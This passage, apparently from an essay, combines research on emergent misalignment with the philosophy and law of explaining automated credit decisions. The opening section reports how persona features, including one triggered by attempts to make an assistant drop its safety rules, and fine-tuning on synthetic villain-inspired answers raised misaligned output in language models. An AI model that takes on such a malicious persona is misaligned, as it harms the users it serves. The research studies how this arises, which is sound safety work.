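Steering supports the link from features to behaviour. Steering with randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never produced coherent misalignment, so the effect was not a general result of disturbing the model. The comparison doesn't show that the features are the units the model uses, because Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders allow equally successful edits.

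The link from web pages to features is only correlational. Vetter and colleagues ranked the pages by running each one through a finished model and recording the feature's average activity. This identifies text that triggers the feature, which may not be the text the model learned it from. The developers of the four models have not published their training data, so the pages came from Dolma 3, and nobody knows whether the models had trained on them.

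Vetter and colleagues acknowledge these limits. It is also somewhat unclear which stage of training was responsible, because all four models had been through post-training. Gemma 3's strongest feature responds to attempts to get an assistant to drop its safety rules, and safety training could have helped form it. Checking for the feature in a copy of the model from the end of pretraining would help settle this.

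#### Training on the pages

As a partial test, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the pages themselves. Training on a feature's top 1,000 pages increased that feature's activity in 21 of 23 cases, so the pages do push a model in the expected direction. But the training did not produce clear emergent misalignment. For three of the features, the researchers also turned human-written pages into answers to suitable prompts. The highest misalignment rate after training on these answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

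They then had GPT-4o mini write new prompts and answers inspired by the same pages. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and remained mostly coherent. The rate was 4.0% when the prompts and answers were inspired by random web pages instead. The content of the pages therefore mattered, but only when a model had rewritten it as an assistant's answers. It is unclear whether the format or the model's way of writing was responsible. Wang and colleagues had also found that ordinary human-written data rarely caused broad misalignment.

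Human-written pages had a weak effect, but they may still matter in pretraining. A model that has already learned to imitate villains may gain little from another thousand pages about them. Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning connects an existing character to the assistant's role, and that synthetic answers make this connection efficiently. If so, the model learned the character in pretraining, and fine-tuning caused the assistant to adopt it.

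Testing the first half of that explanation requires pretraining one model with such pages and another without them, fine-tuning both on the same bad advice, and comparing their features and behaviour. Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to do this. Tice and colleagues tested whether their changes to pretraining protected models from emergent misalignment, and found that the changes did not. But those changes concerned text about AI, whereas many of the pages that activated the persona features were about human villains.

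## How much of the chain a given purpose needs

An investigator who traced a model's malicious answers to web pages about villains could go on to ask why people wrote those pages and why readers enjoy them, and could keep asking such questions indefinitely. This suggests an objection to the contrast between decision and origin explanations. If every explanation leaves out almost all of the causes, a decision explanation that leaves out training seems no more defective than an origin explanation that leaves out the invention of writing.

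### Why no explanation is complete

The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. He describes a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Each of these has causes of its own, and the crash also depended on the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. People who blame the tyre, the drink or the driver's upbringing can therefore all be right, because they disagree only about which part of the history matters for some purpose.

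On this view, calling an explanation "partial" is not a criticism, because nobody could give the entire history. But Lewis notes that an explanation can still be bad because it is false, gives too little information, repeats what the listener already knows or leaves a mistaken belief uncorrected. It can also be true and detailed but cover a part of the history that the listener didn't ask about. For example, a list of the words that made a spam filter reject a message doesn't help someone who wants to know how those words got their weights.

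People often show which part of a causal chain they want by contrasting what happened with something that didn't. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause, but it would equally have been a cause of going to any of the others. In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why it happened this year rather than in other years, while a lack of food reserves may explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries.

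Lewis and Lipton disagree about which causes answer such a question. Lewis looks for a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the alternative. Lipton objects that this condition is too easy to satisfy. If Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would still have been a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash. Lipton therefore looks for a cause in one case that has no counterpart in the other. When a bank refuses Ana a loan but gives one to Ben, Ana's missed payment does not explain the difference if Ben missed one too.

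Lipton adds that comparing two people is usually a substitute for the comparison we would really like, between the same person as they are and as they might have been. With a model, the bank can come close to this by running Ana's application again with one answer changed and the same weights. It can also keep her application as it is and retrain the model on different data, although randomness in training makes that comparison less exact.

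Bas van Fraassen draws a similar lesson from N. R. Hanson's example of a fatal road accident, in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* and the following chapter of a 1980 book. A physician gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake and a town planner as tall shrubs at the turning. The planner holds the defective brake fixed and asks what would have happened without the shrubs, while the carriage-builder does the reverse. Decision and origin explanations differ in the same way, since each holds fixed what the other varies.

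Lewis thinks a "whole explanation" exists, even though nobody could ever know it. Van Fraassen disagrees, arguing that a being who knew everything but had no particular interests would have the information to answer any question but would not yet have an explanation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) is closer to Lewis, who saw nothing special about explaining compared with giving other information. It derives several typical features of explanations from how conversation works, assuming little more than that "why" and "because" are about what depends on what.

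Some answers are still better than others. Van Fraassen counts only factors that are relevant according to science, and Lewis says that if someone wrongly suspects the CIA of causing an event, a good explanation should tell them the CIA was not involved. An explanation is deficient relative to a question, so a critic has to name the question. The objection therefore applies to anyone who calls a decision explanation deficient simply because it leaves out training, but not to someone who asked about training and got an answer about the input.

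### One refused loan

Suppose Ana's bank lends to anyone who scores at least 5 on this formula:

**score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments − 2 × Eastside**

Income is in units of £10,000, and missed payments are counted over the past year. The last term applies only to people who live in a district called Eastside. Ana earns £40,000, missed one payment and lives in Eastside. Her score is 8 − 3 − 2 = 3, so the bank refuses her.

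The bank trained the model on earlier loans, which it labelled "bad" if it had passed them to debt collectors. It called in collectors after one late payment in Eastside but after three elsewhere. People in Eastside repaid as well as anyone else, but their records looked worse. Suppose that training on actual repayments would have removed only the Eastside term from the formula. Ana would then have scored 5 and got the loan.

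Four people might ask why she didn't get it, although the first two could both be Ana:

| Who asks | The question | The comparison that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant who wants to succeed next time | Why did this application fail, rather than one I could make next year? | The same model with a different input |
| An applicant who suspects discrimination | Why me, rather than a similar person from another district? | The same model across many applicants, then the bank's grounds for using the address |
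| An engineer who must prevent a repeat | Why did training produce this formula, rather than one without the fault? | Models trained with different labels |
| A court that assigns responsibility | Why was there a refusal, rather than the result of proper training? | Ana's application under the real model and under a properly trained one |

An applicant who wants to succeed next time needs a decision explanation. With an income of £50,000 Ana would score 5, and with no missed payments she would score 6. The history of the Eastside term would not help her, as long as the bank still uses the same model when she reapplies.

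If she suspects discrimination, that advice could mislead her. Although £50,000 would have been enough, someone with her income and payment record who lived two streets away would also have got the loan. She needs to know that her address changed the result. This is still a decision explanation. If most people in Eastside belong to one ethnic group, she also needs approval rates for each group, which someone can calculate from the finished model.

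Training becomes relevant when the bank defends itself. Under the EU's race equality directive of 2000, a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage can be lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The bank will say that people in Eastside default more often, and Ana has to know what the labels measured to answer that.

The engineer should first check that nobody typed Ana's income as £4,000, since fixing an input error would not require changing the model. Otherwise, the quickest repair is to delete the Eastside term. But if the bank later retrains on the same labels, the fault may come back, perhaps attached to another feature such as the branch where a customer opened an account. To prevent this, the engineer needs an origin explanation, which they can test by retraining on actual repayments. They don't need to know which old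 loans contributed most.

A court may need to connect the two explanations. If it decides that the bank chose its labels carelessly, it still has to decide whether this led the bank to refuse Ana the loan. That means comparing f(x; A(D, r)) with f(x; A(D′, r)), where D′ has the correct labels. Her score rises from 3 to 5 with the correct labels, so the bank would have approved her. Her neighbour Carl earns £30,000 and also missed one payment. His score rises only from 1 to 3, so the bank would still have refused him. The Eastside term has the same origin in both cases, but the labels changed the decision only for Ana.

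With a more complicated model, the result might depend on the random seed. If 80 of 100 properly trained models would have accepted Ana, a court using a "more likely than not" standard could find in her favour. The court would also have to decide who was responsible for the labels. A causal comparison can't settle that, since the borrowers who paid late are also part of the causal history but had no duty to Ana.

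### What the law requires about decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

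The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, but the actual assessment had rated her as not creditworthy.

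On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not remove the duty to explain. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which takes the model as given. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the software used and how it used them.

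The Austrian court had also asked whether a company must provide "information on the origin of the parameters or input variables". The Court of Justice gave a single general answer to all its questions. That answer did not mention origins, so it neither required an account of training nor ruled one out.

The explanation should arguably go further, because the Court says that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view and contest the decision. If Ana learns only that £50,000 would have been enough, she can't discover her best argument, which is that the labels measured the bank's own collection policy. But an explanation of every choice in training would not be concise.

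The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds another right, to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision. Article 86, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, doesn't mention training. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal.

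It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left Article 86 unchanged. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the regulation postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment. The rules that classify these systems as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

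Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it depends on a classification that does not apply yet. Most systems already on the market in December 2027 will come under the high-risk rules only if their developers significantly change the design. In December 2026, the GDPR is therefore a safer basis for a claim like Ana's.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to send an *adverse-action notice*, normally within 30 days. The notice must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the Act's Regulation B, the lender must give the principal reasons, and it is not enough to state that the applicant's score was too low. But under the official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can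 list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. An applicant may learn less from such a notice than from a counterfactual, and the lender need not include anything about training.

### What the law requires about data

Other laws cover the beginning of the chain. Article 10 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage how they choose, collect, label and clean their data. They will have to state their assumptions about what the data measure and look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Stating the assumptions might expose the mistake in Ana's case, because the provider would have to write down that "passed to debt collectors" stands for "did not repay". For credit scoring, these duties also start on 2 December 2027.

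Looking for bias can require information that a developer does not normally use. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that a health algorithm disadvantaged Black patients only because they had records of race, which the algorithm did not use. The Omnibus therefore added Article 4a to the AI Act, replacing a narrower exception in Article 10. Article 4a lets developers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data is not enough. They have to restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

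Documentation of high-risk systems is mainly for regulators, and Article 10 gives Ana no right to see it. Under the amended European Union rules, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through the regulator if they need it for their work. An equality body could therefore learn about the labels even if Ana could not.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the training content using an official template. Providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027.

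California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, the types of label, any cleaning and its purpose, and whether the developers used synthetic data.

Article 53 and AB 2013 do not cover the bank's formula, because it is neither a general-purpose model nor generative AI. If the bank used a language model to assess applications, Ana could read a public summary of that model's training data, but she could not tell from it what led the bank to refuse her application.

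### The missing link

None of these duties explicitly requires anyone to show how particular data or labels led to a particular decision:

| Duty | Who gets the information | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person affected | How the system used that person's data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US adverse-action notice | The applicant | The principal reasons for refusal |
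| AI Act, Article 10 | Mainly regulators | The choice, preparation and likely biases of the data |
| AI Act, Article 53 (public summary) | The public | The content used for training |
| California's AB 2013 | The public | The datasets and their preparation |

Article 10 comes closest, because a provider can't look for harmful biases in data without considering how the data will affect outputs. But the provider only has to consider outputs in general. Lewis distinguishes explaining why struck matches light from explaining why one particular match lit. Article 10 requires something like the general explanation, while a court deciding Ana's case might need an explanation of the particular output.

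Discrimination law gives banks an indirect reason to establish the link. Under the race equality directive, if a claimant presents facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none. A bank may find this difficult if it cannot say where the Eastside term came from, so it has reason to keep its training records and run comparisons even though no rule requires it to.

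### Objections to requiring the link

The cost of retraining is a serious objection for large language models, but a much weaker one for a formula with three terms, which an ordinary computer can retrain in seconds. One retrained model can also rescore every Eastside applicant, so the bank does not need a new experiment for each complaint. A more lasting problem is keeping old training data, which conflicts with the GDPR's rule against storing personal data for longer than necessary. A duty to explain the link would have to specify how long developers should keep the data.

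Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets meant it did not have to tell CK more. The Court of Justice did not accept secrecy as a general excuse. A company that makes this claim must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when granting it would reveal a trade secret.

The same procedure could work for training records, which contain other customers' personal details. An independent expert could retrain the model under a court's supervision and report only whether the decision changed. The applicant would have to trust the expert, but may otherwise have to trust the company. The Austrian court worried that companies could otherwise give false information without anyone noticing. The court's expert had proposed giving CK the formula, the values it assigned to her, and a list of scores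 calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

Developers can also object that nobody can reliably identify the training examples behind a decision. This is a good argument against a law requiring a list of responsible records. Lee and colleagues, for instance, got almost unrelated influence rankings when they changed the seed. But a court can instead ask about the effect of a choice, such as a label or a filter. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect of a label by training models that differed in nothing else. A duty to test a specific, disputed choice would be much easier to meet than a duty to trace every decision to individual records.

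Many banks buy their scores from another company and have neither the weights nor the training data. From December 2027, Article 25 of the AI Act, as amended, will require providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers that specify the information and technical access the providers need to comply with the Act. But the Act doesn't require an account of how the training data led to a decision, so a bank and its supplier could comply and still be unable to tell a court why living in Eastside lowered Ana's score by two points.
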